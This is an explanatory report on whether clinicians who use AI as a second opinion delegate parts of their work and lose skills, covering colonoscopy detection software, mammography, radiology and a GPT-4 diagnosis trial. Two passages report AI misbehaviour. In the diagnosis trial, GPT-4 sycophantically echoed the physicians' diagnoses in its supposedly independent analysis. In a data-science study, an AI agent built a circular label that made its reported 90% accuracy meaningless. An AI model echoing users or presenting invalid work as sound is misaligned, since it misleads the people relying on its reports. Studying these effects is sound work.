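# How experts who use AI as a second opinion come to delegate parts of their work to it, and whether their skills decay

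## What it means to use AI as a second opinion, and what it means to lose a skill

Professionals in medicine, accounting, aviation and software now work with AI systems that can do parts of their jobs, such as marking a suspicious spot on a scan or suggesting a diagnosis. In most of these settings, a person still signs off the result. Common advice is for that person to use the AI as a second opinion, forming their own judgement before looking at its answer. Do experts get worse at their jobs if they keep the final judgement but let AI do some of the work that leads to it?

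Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine, especially colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera. Interpreting this evidence requires knowing when the expert saw the AI output, which part of the work the AI did, and what kind of decline a study could detect.

### The order of events

Suppose a radiologist has a chest X-ray and a program that scores the film for signs of cancer. The score is a second opinion if the radiologist reads the film and records a conclusion before seeing it, and a first opinion if the radiologist sees it before looking at the film. In concurrent use, the output appears while the radiologist is still scanning the film, for example as a circle on the image.

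The same program, with the same accuracy, can serve in all of these ways. They differ in how much the expert has done before seeing the output. When the AI gives a second opinion, the radiologist has already searched and interpreted the whole film unaided, and has written down an answer that the AI cannot alter. When the AI gives the first opinion, the radiologist's work leans towards checking the AI's answer. With concurrent use, it is harder to establish how much the radiologist did unaided, because the radiologist may be unable to tell afterwards whether they noticed the shadow on the film or the AI's circle around it first.

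The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for makers of detection software, lists this timing among the factors that may affect a clinician's performance with such a device, and gives "concurrent or second read" as examples. Radiologists call it a second read when the software's output comes after an unaided reading.

Any professional task consists of sub-tasks, such as searching an image, classifying a finding or choosing the next test. Selective delegation means letting AI do some of these, with little or no checking, while doing the others oneself. It can happen even under a rule that the expert must judge first. A radiologist might describe an obvious mass carefully but skip the slow search of the lung's edges, expecting the AI to catch anything there. The radiologist would still record an opinion first, as the rule requires, but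 would have left part of the search to the AI.

The safeguard against this is verification, which means checking an AI output against the evidence before accepting it. Some outputs take much more work to verify than others. A radiologist can check a circle the program drew on a film by looking inside it. But to check that the program was right to leave the rest of the film unmarked, the radiologist has to search the rest of the film, which is the work the program was supposed to save.

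### One colonoscopy, taken apart

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and watches the live video for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over years, so doctors generally remove them on sight.

The software that matters most in this setting is computer-aided detection (CADe). The FDA defines CADe devices as those that identify, mark, highlight or otherwise direct attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. That guidance covers radiology and leaves out live procedures, but the colonoscopy tools do the same job on video, flagging suspected growths on the screen in real time. The FDA's companion guidance separates CADe from computer-assisted diagnosis (CADx), which also assesses what the doctor is looking at. A CADx device may give the likelihood of disease, its type, severity or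 stage, or a recommended intervention.

| Sub-task | What the doctor does | What software can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Guides the scope to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly | Nothing, with CADe |
| Searching | Aims the camera at each stretch of wall, opens up folds, washes away residue and scans the picture | The scanning of the picture; the doctor still aims the camera |
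| Noticing | Picks out a growth against the normal lining | Most of it: CADe marks the suspected growth |
| Classifying | Judges from shape, colour and surface whether the growth is probably an adenoma, a harmless polyp or a cancer | Little with CADe; much of it with CADx |
| Deciding | Removes the growth, leaves it or refers the patient | Nothing with CADe; some CADx devices may recommend an action |

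A doctor using CADe still decides what to do about every growth that the doctor or the software detects. But if the doctor waits for the software to flag growths and it misses a flat adenoma, nobody makes a decision about that adenoma. An expert can therefore keep full authority over the outcome while delegating the part of the work on which the outcome most depends.

Searching is hard to classify in the table because it takes both manual and visual skill. CADe can mark only what the camera shows, so neither the doctor nor the software can see a growth behind an unopened fold. The two skills probably also depend on each other. A doctor who is actively looking will turn the camera back towards a doubtful shadow, while one who is watching for the software's marks has less reason to.

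The usual measure of performance on the whole procedure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds only one of a patient's five adenomas scores as well as a doctor who finds all five. The rate also depends on the patients, since older people have more adenomas. And because it reflects steering, searching and noticing together, we can't tell from a fall in a doctor's ADR which sub-task got worse.

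### Decay, slackened effort and failure to learn

The test for lost skill is unassisted performance, which is how well the expert does the task with the AI off. Suppose a doctor who has worked with CADe for a year does a week of colonoscopies without it and finds fewer adenomas than comparable colleagues who never used it. This result has at least three possible explanations.

Skill decay, which many sources call deskilling, is the loss through lack of practice of an ability the doctor once had. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) reviews existing accounts of how physicians might lose skills and describes one group of them as substitution followed by atrophy: software takes over a task, the clinician gets fewer chances to practice it and be corrected, and the ability weakens. A doctor who had lost the skill of spotting a flat adenoma would miss it even when looking as hard as possible.

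The doctor may also still have the old ability but be trying or attending less. This is slackened effort, which much of the discussion overlooks. In the best-known colonoscopy study, from Poland, the ADR without AI fell from 28.4% before the tool arrived to 22.4% afterwards, and many commentators took this as a loss of skill. But the researchers, quoted in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, suggested that continuous exposure can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without AI, which describes their effort and attitude rather than their ability.

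The remaining possibility is failure to learn, where the doctor never acquired the skill because AI did that part of the work during training. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, divide this into never-skilling, where the learner doesn't develop a competence they should have, and mis-skilling, where they develop a flawed competence that appears sound. They mention a second-year resident (a doctor in specialist training) who had a "flawless" AI-generated note but struggled to explain its reasoning when asked. This resident seems never to have learned the skill, rather than to have lost it.

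Tsim and colleagues set deskilling beside these two, define it as regression through disuse, and cite the Polish study for it. Their scheme has no category for reduced effort, so anyone who uses it to sort findings will tend to attribute every drop in experienced doctors' performance to disuse, including drops that a reminder might have reversed. This matters because the remedies differ. Practice treats decay and teaching treats failure to learn, while reduced effort might respond to a simple on-screen notice that the software is off.

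Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, differs from skill decay because it occurs while the AI is in use. A doctor might accept a wrong suggestion in the morning and do excellent unaided work in the afternoon, so an experiment that finds automation bias does not show that skills have decayed. Germenis reports that some accounts nevertheless treat automation bias as a kind of deskilling because it distorts clinical judgement. Automation bias and skill decay can also make each other worse. For example, a doctor who can no longer classify polyps will struggle to notice when the software misclassifies one.

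### How one could tell them apart

The simplest way to distinguish reduced effort, a decayed skill and a skill never learned is to take the AI away for a while. If the doctor had only been making less effort, performance should recover almost as soon as they realise the AI will no longer mark anything for them. If the skill has decayed, the first sessions should go badly and later ones gradually better. Someone who never learned the skill should improve most slowly, and perhaps only with a teacher. Because working without AI is also practice, a single retest after three months could show full recovery in all three cases, so the change in performance over the first few days is more informative.

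Strong incentives offer a second way to tell lost ability from reduced effort. In a hypothetical example, doctors watch 100 video clips that each contain one polyp. Doctors who have never used AI find 80 of the polyps under ordinary conditions and 84 when the stakes are high. Doctors accustomed to CADe find 70 under ordinary conditions. If they also find 84 when the stakes are high, the whole gap was due to effort. If they find only 74, both groups have improved by four and the gap of ten remains, so the likely explanation is lost ability. A result of 79 would suggest some of each. The doctors who have never used AI need to face the same stakes because high stakes make nearly everyone try harder.

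This second test has weaknesses. People try harder than usual when they know someone is testing them, so the "ordinary day" figure should come from routine work. Clips also leave out aiming the camera, so they measure noticing much better than searching. Finally, people can't fully control their attention. A habit of waiting for marks might persist even when someone sincerely wants to look properly, and it would then look like decay.

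Distinguishing decay from failure to learn requires a record of how someone performed before using AI. A doctor who found 80 polyps before the software arrived and now finds 70 has got worse. A newly qualified doctor who finds 70 may never have done better, and should be compared with doctors at the same stage who trained without AI. Comparison with people who never had AI also helps identify changes unrelated to it, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload. Germenis adds a subtler case, in which a physician keeps a skill but the disease categories it applied to are redefined. That physician would pass an old test but still have trouble with new cases.

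### How many clinicians use AI, and how many worry

Doctors and nurses who have never used AI at work are becoming rare. According to Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), the share of US doctors who had never used generative AI at work fell from 43% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the share of nurses fell from 34% to 18%. Over the same year, weekly use at work rose from 38% to 74% among doctors and from 46% to 70% among nurses. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, November 2026) reports a survey by the company Doximity in which more than half of physicians used AI daily.

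Clinicians reported these figures themselves, and usage logs are consistent with them. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. Its monthly active users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where they have less skill to lose and the more plausible risk is that they never build it. None of these numbers measures the use of CADe, which is a different kind of software.

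Scientific American reported in June 2026 that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures match those of Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference tools and so has a commercial interest in how clinicians look things up. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels between 11 and 14 March 2026. With samples of that size, the seven-point difference between the professions could easily be chance, but the finding that a large majority is concerned is much more reliable.

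In a larger survey, the American Medical Association asked 1,692 US physicians about AI in 2026, and 1,163 of them answered a question on skill loss. Seventy per cent were somewhat or very concerned about medical students and residents, 40% about their colleagues and 28% about themselves. Among physicians with less than ten years in practice, 35% were concerned about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than thirty. The question used the phrase "loss of skills" for every group, although students are mostly at risk of failing to learn skills. Physicians may be right that trainees are more exposed, or they may find it easier to imagine decline in other people.

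## What happens when experts are told to judge first and consult AI second

Having experts judge before they see the AI's output is usually meant to protect their judgement from anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one sees. A radiologist who sees a cancer score of 80% before looking at the scan will probably settle on a higher estimate than one who looks at the scan first. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, can occur whether the expert sees the AI's output before or after judging, but it is probably weaker when the expert already has a written answer to compare with the AI's.

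*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports that people's final judgements shifted towards the system's predictions whether or not the system was accurate. Time pressure made the shift larger. Patients may also prefer doctors to form an assessment before receiving AI support. In the experiments behind *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants who read about imaginary consultations volunteered this preference.

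### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment designed with older tools in mind. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from what the researchers presented as an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

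Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of films correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the films that came with a wrong suggestion. Since every film came with a suggestion, the experiment can't show how many of these errors the radiologists would have made alone.

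In a pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, which appeared in July 2026, ten readers interpreted a set of mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in the cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, each lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are small next to the fall in sensitivity, so some readers probably looked at a cancer but dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it.

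False marks did no comparable harm in the same study. When the tool had marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with its help and 21% without. False marks probably did less harm because marks are easier to check than unmarked tissue. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had ten readers and only 14 missed cancers, but a fall of 32 points is hard to attribute to chance.

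Researchers disagree about how well experience protects readers from an AI's false positives. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

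### How the order got into the rules

Second reading is much older than the current debate about AI. In June 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, a computer system that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. According to the FDA's announcement (1998), the radiologist first reviewed the mammograms in the conventional way, then switched the system on and rechecked the marked areas on the original films for anything missed. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) record also states that the radiologist saw the marks only after the initial reading, and that their purpose was to minimise "observational oversights".

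The FDA was concerned about missed cancers, and neither text mentions anchoring. The agency estimated that radiologists missed 20 cancers for every 80 that routine screening found, and that in about half of the missed cases they had overlooked cancerous features. In studies by the manufacturer, ImageChecker raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. This gain depends on radiologists completing a full search of their own before the software adds a second one. If they began to search less carefully because they knew the marks were coming, the software would replace part of their search, and some of the gain would disappear.

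The FDA (2002) approved a second mammography system, MammoReader, in nearly the same words. In 2017, the agency accepted QuantX as the first diagnostic software intended as a second reader for breast MRI, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*.

Second reading is now one of several ways to use AI software. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA suggests testing a second reader by having clinicians interpret each case alone and then immediately see the software's output. For devices meant for concurrent use, it suggests that clinicians read the cases with and without the software in separate sessions, normally at least four weeks apart so that they don't remember the images. In the second-reader test, clinicians know during the unaided reading that help will follow. If that makes them less careful, their unaided score will be too low and the software will look more useful than it is.

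The FDA still expects clinicians to review the whole case themselves, whenever they see the AI's output. It offers manufacturers a model warning that the user "should not rely solely on the output" and should perform a full systematic review of the patient's data. Overjet's dental X-ray software, a "concurrent read" product, is similarly described in its Innolitics (2023) entry as not replacing a complete review by the dentist. The dentist must still search the whole image, as the radiologist did in 1998, but can now see the software's marks before finishing.

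*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, instead requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them notice faults, disregard, override or reverse the output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. It does not require them to judge before they see the output. Its most demanding check applies to remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

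These duties are not yet in force. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, which are already covered by EU safety law and include medical devices, according to the *Article 14* page of an independent website about the Act. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises Article 14 for focusing on providers and not sufficiently addressing two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which it is used. It also predicts that the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce. Awareness may not help much, since a radiologist who knows about automation bias can still miss a cancer that the AI hasn't marked.

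### The same AI before or after the expert's answer

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is an early direct comparison of the two orders. Its participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers, then saw the output and could revise.

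The software put a red triangle beside any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, and those who answered first reported 65%. To isolate the effect of the triangle, the researchers compared findings rated just below and just above 60%, for which the evidence was almost the same. Among radiologists who saw the output at once, the share of findings they reported rose from 20% just below the line to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. The triangle had little extra effect on findings that the lead radiologist had classed as critical for the animal, perhaps because the participants took more care over those.

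Answering first did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. They were right on 90% of findings, compared with 91% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start and 94% for the AI alone. On the findings where the correct answer was clearest, answering first seemed to help when the AI was wrong (66% accuracy compared with 62%) and to hurt when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Anchoring would produce differences in this direction, but with 19 participants they could be due to chance.

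The eight radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, which surprised the researchers. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only about 5% of the time. Every answer was a yes or a no, so one side had to be wrong in each disagreement, and the AI's better overall accuracy means that it was usually the radiologist. Answering first kept the radiologists from adopting the AI's errors, but also from accepting most of its corrections. They rated the AI as less useful than the other group did, which is understandable because they used it so little.

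The same problem can arise even when experts are not told to judge first. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School on a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed most of them, yet its assistance did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar's team concluded that the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's output, an error the team calls automation neglect. Asking people to commit to an answer first may well make this error more common, since few people like to reverse a recorded decision.

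### A trial with a language model

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in a broader task, diagnosing a patient from a written case. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six cases in an hour. The cases came from real patients and included the history, physical examination and laboratory results. For each case, the physician gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

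The AI was GPT-4 with custom instructions. The 27 physicians in the first-opinion arm pasted the case into it and could use its output from the start. The 43 in the second-opinion arm began without the AI, using conventional resources such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. They then pasted in the case together with their answers. The AI produced its own analysis, then a table comparing and criticising both sets of diagnoses, and the physicians had to either revise or keep their answers.

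Physicians who used the AI as a first opinion scored 85% on average, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 82%. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of the second opinion to 7.6 points in favour of the first. The researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap, so it was poorly suited to detecting smaller ones.

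Both groups did better than the 75% scored with conventional resources alone. That 75% comes from the answers the second-opinion physicians wrote before seeing the AI, so the rise from 75% to 82% is an improvement by the same people on the same cases. Part of it may come simply from taking another look.

Everett and colleagues report that the AI working alone had an average score of 87% and a median of 89.5%. In the abstract they give 90% without naming the measure, which is probably the median rounded up. All three figures appear to come from the same 30 AI responses, five for each case. The average is the fair figure to compare with the physicians' 85% and 82%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

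The order mattered more for the decisions that would affect a patient most directly. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The two groups scored about the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. One would expect this kind of advantage from anchoring on a good adviser. The AI's answers were better on average than the physicians' unaided ones, so staying close to them raised the score. Judging first should help mainly when the AI is wrong, but Everett and colleagues did not report separate scores for those cases.

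Recording their own answers first did not fully protect the second-opinion physicians from bad advice either. After they consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### Departures from the instructions

Six of the 43 physicians in the second-opinion arm did not always follow the procedure. Some pasted in only the case, without their own answers, and some did not start a new conversation for each case. Everyone in the first-opinion arm followed the instructions, though they had fewer steps to skip. The researchers had initial answers for all 146 second-opinion cases, so physicians who pasted in only the case had still judged first, but the AI could not compare their reasoning with its own.

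The six also seem to have been fast. The mean time per case was 688 seconds in the second-opinion arm and 631 in the first-opinion arm, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers removed the six, the second-opinion mean rose to 723 seconds, and the gap of 92 seconds was statistically significant. If the six completed about as many cases each as their colleagues, they averaged roughly 470 seconds per case, about four minutes less than the physicians who followed the procedure. The shortcut may not explain all of that difference, since people who work quickly may also be more likely to skip instructions. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

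Following the procedure properly took about 15% longer than letting the AI go first. Fogliato and colleagues found no such delay, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. One possible reason the results differ is that diagnosing from a written case involves much more writing and rereading than ticking findings on an X-ray.

The trial's conditions favoured compliance. A member of the study team ran every session and was available to help, and the participants were paid volunteers who were told to put quality ahead of the number of cases. Even so, about one in seven of those told to judge first took a shortcut within an hour. Ordinary clinics have none of these safeguards, and doctors there who check the AI's work have less time for the next patient.

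The AI also invited physicians to question its analysis. In the second-opinion arm, 14 of the 43 physicians typed nothing beyond the required input, compared with 3 of the 27 in the first-opinion arm. But all 14 changed their answers after reading the AI's output.

This might mean that these 14 physicians accepted the AI's suggestions without checking them, but the trial can't establish that. The AI's table already listed supporting and conflicting evidence for each diagnosis, so a physician could check it against the case without typing anything. A change could also be as small as adding one next step. Everett and colleagues do not report whether the changes were improvements.

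The physicians still differed strikingly from the veterinary radiologists, who hardly ever deferred to the AI. The radiologists saw only a percentage and a triangle, while the physicians read reasons in fluent prose and had to decide explicitly whether to revise. The physicians were also filling in open lists, where they could easily add an item without admitting a mistake. Experts may be much more likely to keep a recorded first answer when the AI shows only a flag than when it gives a written argument, but two such different studies aren't enough to establish this.

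### Anchoring in the other direction

A second opinion is more useful when it is independent of the first. The custom instructions in the Everett trial told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. But the answers arrived in the same message as the case, and a language model generates its output from all the text in the conversation, so the answers could still influence the AI's analysis.

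To see whether this mattered, Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each arm, drawn from the same two patients. In the second-opinion arm, the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's initial ones in 48% of cases. In the first-opinion arm, the AI had produced its lists without any physician's answers, and the researchers compared these lists with the initial answers from the second-opinion arm. They contained all three of a physician's diagnoses in only 3% of cases, which indicates how often the AI and a physician would arrive at the same diagnoses separately. For the recommended next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of second-opinion cases and 24% of first-opinion cases.

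The result is exploratory, since it is based on two patients and an analysis that the researchers devised after reading the transcripts. It fits earlier work on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Researchers have linked this tendency to training that rewards the answers people prefer. GPT-4 is an old model, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

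The AI listed five diagnoses and the physician listed three, so the AI could repeat all three and add two of its own. The physician may mistake the repetition for confirmation. A physician who has missed the right diagnosis has less reason to keep looking after seeing all three of their suggestions on the AI's list.

The physicians who broke the rules by pasting in only the case probably received a more independent opinion than those who followed them. A fairly simple remedy is to have the AI analyse the case alone and have the software hold back the result until the physician has recorded an answer. ImageChecker was already independent in this way, because it analysed the film without access to the radiologist's opinion.

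### Changing the second reading itself

In the studies by Fogliato and Everett, each expert consulted the AI on every case. An organisation can instead use AI to decide which cases need a second human opinion. European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which AI software scored one group's mammograms for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, which they could see before making their own judgement.

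Among the trial's 105,934 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and standard double reading found 5.0. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) published these results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Sánchez (2026) presents them with the trial's other analyses in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

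EMJ's *AI Boosts Cancer Detection in Swedish Mammography Trial* reports 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without, a 44% reduction in workload. If the two groups were the same size, that is about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1.

Dropping most of the second readings could have let dangerous tumours go undetected. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are found after a screening that did not detect them. Sánchez reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for AI being no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. None of the analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused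 harm), so it remains uncertain how much the additional detections benefit patients.

The ScreenTrustCAD study kept both human readings and added the AI as a third. The radiologists could not see the AI's result while they read. If the AI's risk score for a mammogram passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This design rules out anchoring during the initial readings, but radiologists still have to do both of them.

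The organisers of the MASAI trial openly delegated a large part of the work. They chose which women would have only one human reader and then counted the cancers that screening missed. Nobody keeps such a count when an individual physician quietly skips a step. The trial did not examine how well the radiologists read mammograms without AI after working this way. The 44% drop in readings also gives them 44% less practice, unless each of them reads for more women than before.

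## Why an expert short of time stops doing or checking every part

Time spent on one patient can't be spent on another, so an expert with enough patients has to spend less time on each. Such an expert may skip part of a task without being lazy or especially impressed by the AI. A small model shows how a shortage of time alone can change the way someone uses AI.

### A model of the choice

Suppose that for each sub-task the expert can work in several ways, each with a time in minutes and a chance of error. The expert picks the way with the lowest cost:

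cost = (price of a minute × minutes) + expected error

An expert would accept some extra error, measured in percentage points, to save a minute. They would accept more as the waiting room fills up and less when a mistake would do more harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist has to classify a finding on a scan. Judging first and then consulting the AI takes 5 minutes and leaves a 3% chance of error. Reading the AI's answer first and then checking it takes 2 minutes and leaves a 5% chance of error. Accepting the answer unchecked takes 0.2 minutes and leaves an 8% chance of error.

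| Way of working | Minutes | Error | Cost if a minute is worth 0.4 points | Cost at 1 point | Cost at 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then consult the AI | 5 | 3% | **5.0** | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| Read the AI first, then check it | 2 | 5% | 5.8 | **7.0** | 9.0 |
| Accept the AI's answer | 0.2 | 8% | 8.1 | 8.2 | **8.4** |

Switching from using the AI as a second opinion to checking its answers saves three minutes and adds two points of error, so it is worthwhile when the expert values a minute at more than 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, points of error. Switching from checking the answers to accepting them unchecked saves 1.8 minutes and adds three points, so it is worthwhile when a minute is worth more than 3 ÷ 1.8, or about 1.67, points.

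The number of scans in a day can determine how the radiologist uses the AI. With 300 minutes and 60 scans, the radiologist has five minutes for each, enough to use the AI as a second opinion every time. With 100 scans, the radiologist minimizes total error by using it as a second opinion on a third of them and checking its answer on the rest. With 150, the radiologist only has time to check its answers. With 300, the radiologist has to accept more than half of its answers unchecked. The AI's accuracy and the radiologist's beliefs about it are the same on all four days.

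*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a more general version, in which a worker either does a task by hand or delegates it to AI and then decides how hard to check the result. In the paper's standard example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If checking catches half of the AI's errors and the worker redoes those cases, success rises from 65% to about 78% (65 + 35 × 0.5 × 0.75). The worker therefore does better by delegating than by working alone, but only if they check the AI's results well enough.

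Huang and colleagues prove that the best choice for a worker in their model is always manual work, checked delegation or unchecked delegation, and that a tiny difference in ability can change which of these is best. When time or attention is limited, some workers who would have done the work by hand no longer can, and those who are also poor at checking switch to accepting whatever the AI produces. The workers in the model, who have no biases or false beliefs, give up quality because their employer loses more from an error than they do.

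### Memory, vigilance and the work of checking

The times and error rates in such a model depend partly on human limits. People can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. A physician who has written down three diagnoses and then receives five from an AI may have eight to compare, each with its own evidence, and must keep looking back at the page. This may partly explain why physicians who followed the second-opinion procedure in the Everett trial took about 15% longer than those who saw the AI's output first.

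People also get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. A doctor who checks 50 AI answers a day will get about four wrong ones if the AI is wrong 8% of the time, but only one every two days if it is wrong 1% of the time. Suppose that, in the radiologist's example, lapses of attention raise the error rate of checking from 5% to 7%. Checking is then never the best option. As the list grows, the radiologist goes straight from using the AI as a second opinion to accepting its answers. The switch happens when a minute is worth about 1.04 points.

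Checking is especially slow when the expert did not work out the answer themselves, and an explanation from the AI doesn't necessarily help. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when following them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to look closely. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a study based on interviews about cancer care, a few participants had already seen colleagues click and move on because it was much easier than verifying.

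*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) examined the trade-off between finishing a task and checking it. Twenty professionals had 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. Left to itself, the agent created a "leaver" label from the same variables it then used to predict that label, so its accuracy of about 90% was meaningless. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem up and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the task. Everyone had the same time limit, so the study can't show how they would have behaved with more time.

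### Experiments with a clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 316 lay people solved puzzles that involved prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of puzzles, an acceptable but inferior one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw a timer with a recommendation to finish each puzzle within 60 seconds.

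Among people who saw the AI's recommendation first, the timer raised the share of inferior or wrong recommendations they followed from 41% to 59%. Among those who had to answer before seeing it, the share rose from 36% to 44%, an increase the researchers call marginal. Some of this agreement would have happened anyway, since a hurried person can choose the inferior medicine without the AI's help.

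The timer also sped up people who saw the AI's advice first more than those who answered first. Both groups took a little under 80 seconds per puzzle without the timer, but with it the first group took 41 seconds and the second took 55. Relying on the AI was fairly sensible in these conditions, since the timer lowered the average score by only three points in both groups, compared with 15 points among people who had no AI.

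Experts also relied more on AI under time pressure, but the effect was smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. They gave the AI's answer a weight of 0.48 with unlimited time and 0.54 with a ten-second countdown, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 cases under each condition. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases this difference is only suggestive.

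In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave found that time pressure did not make people rely more on a chatbot. They gave 485 people puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong, along with a chatbot that sometimes gave that wrong answer confidently. Half of them had 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit made people less accurate, but they did not consult the chatbot more often (50% of puzzles, compared with 54% without a limit) or follow its wrong answers more often (72%, compared with 75%).

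The results probably conflict partly because participants in this experiment had to open a chat and ask for help, which used up some of their 30 seconds. In the other two experiments, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically. A deadline should make people rely on AI more only if using it is quicker than working out the answer themselves.

The effect of a deadline may also depend on which step it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work in which people answered first, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise. Giving people less time for the first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, and giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on it less. A doctor who judges first and then runs out of time may therefore keep the first answer and skip consulting the AI.

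### Harder cases

Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even where it was less accurate. One might hope that busy experts would do the opposite, saving time on easy cases to spend it on hard ones.

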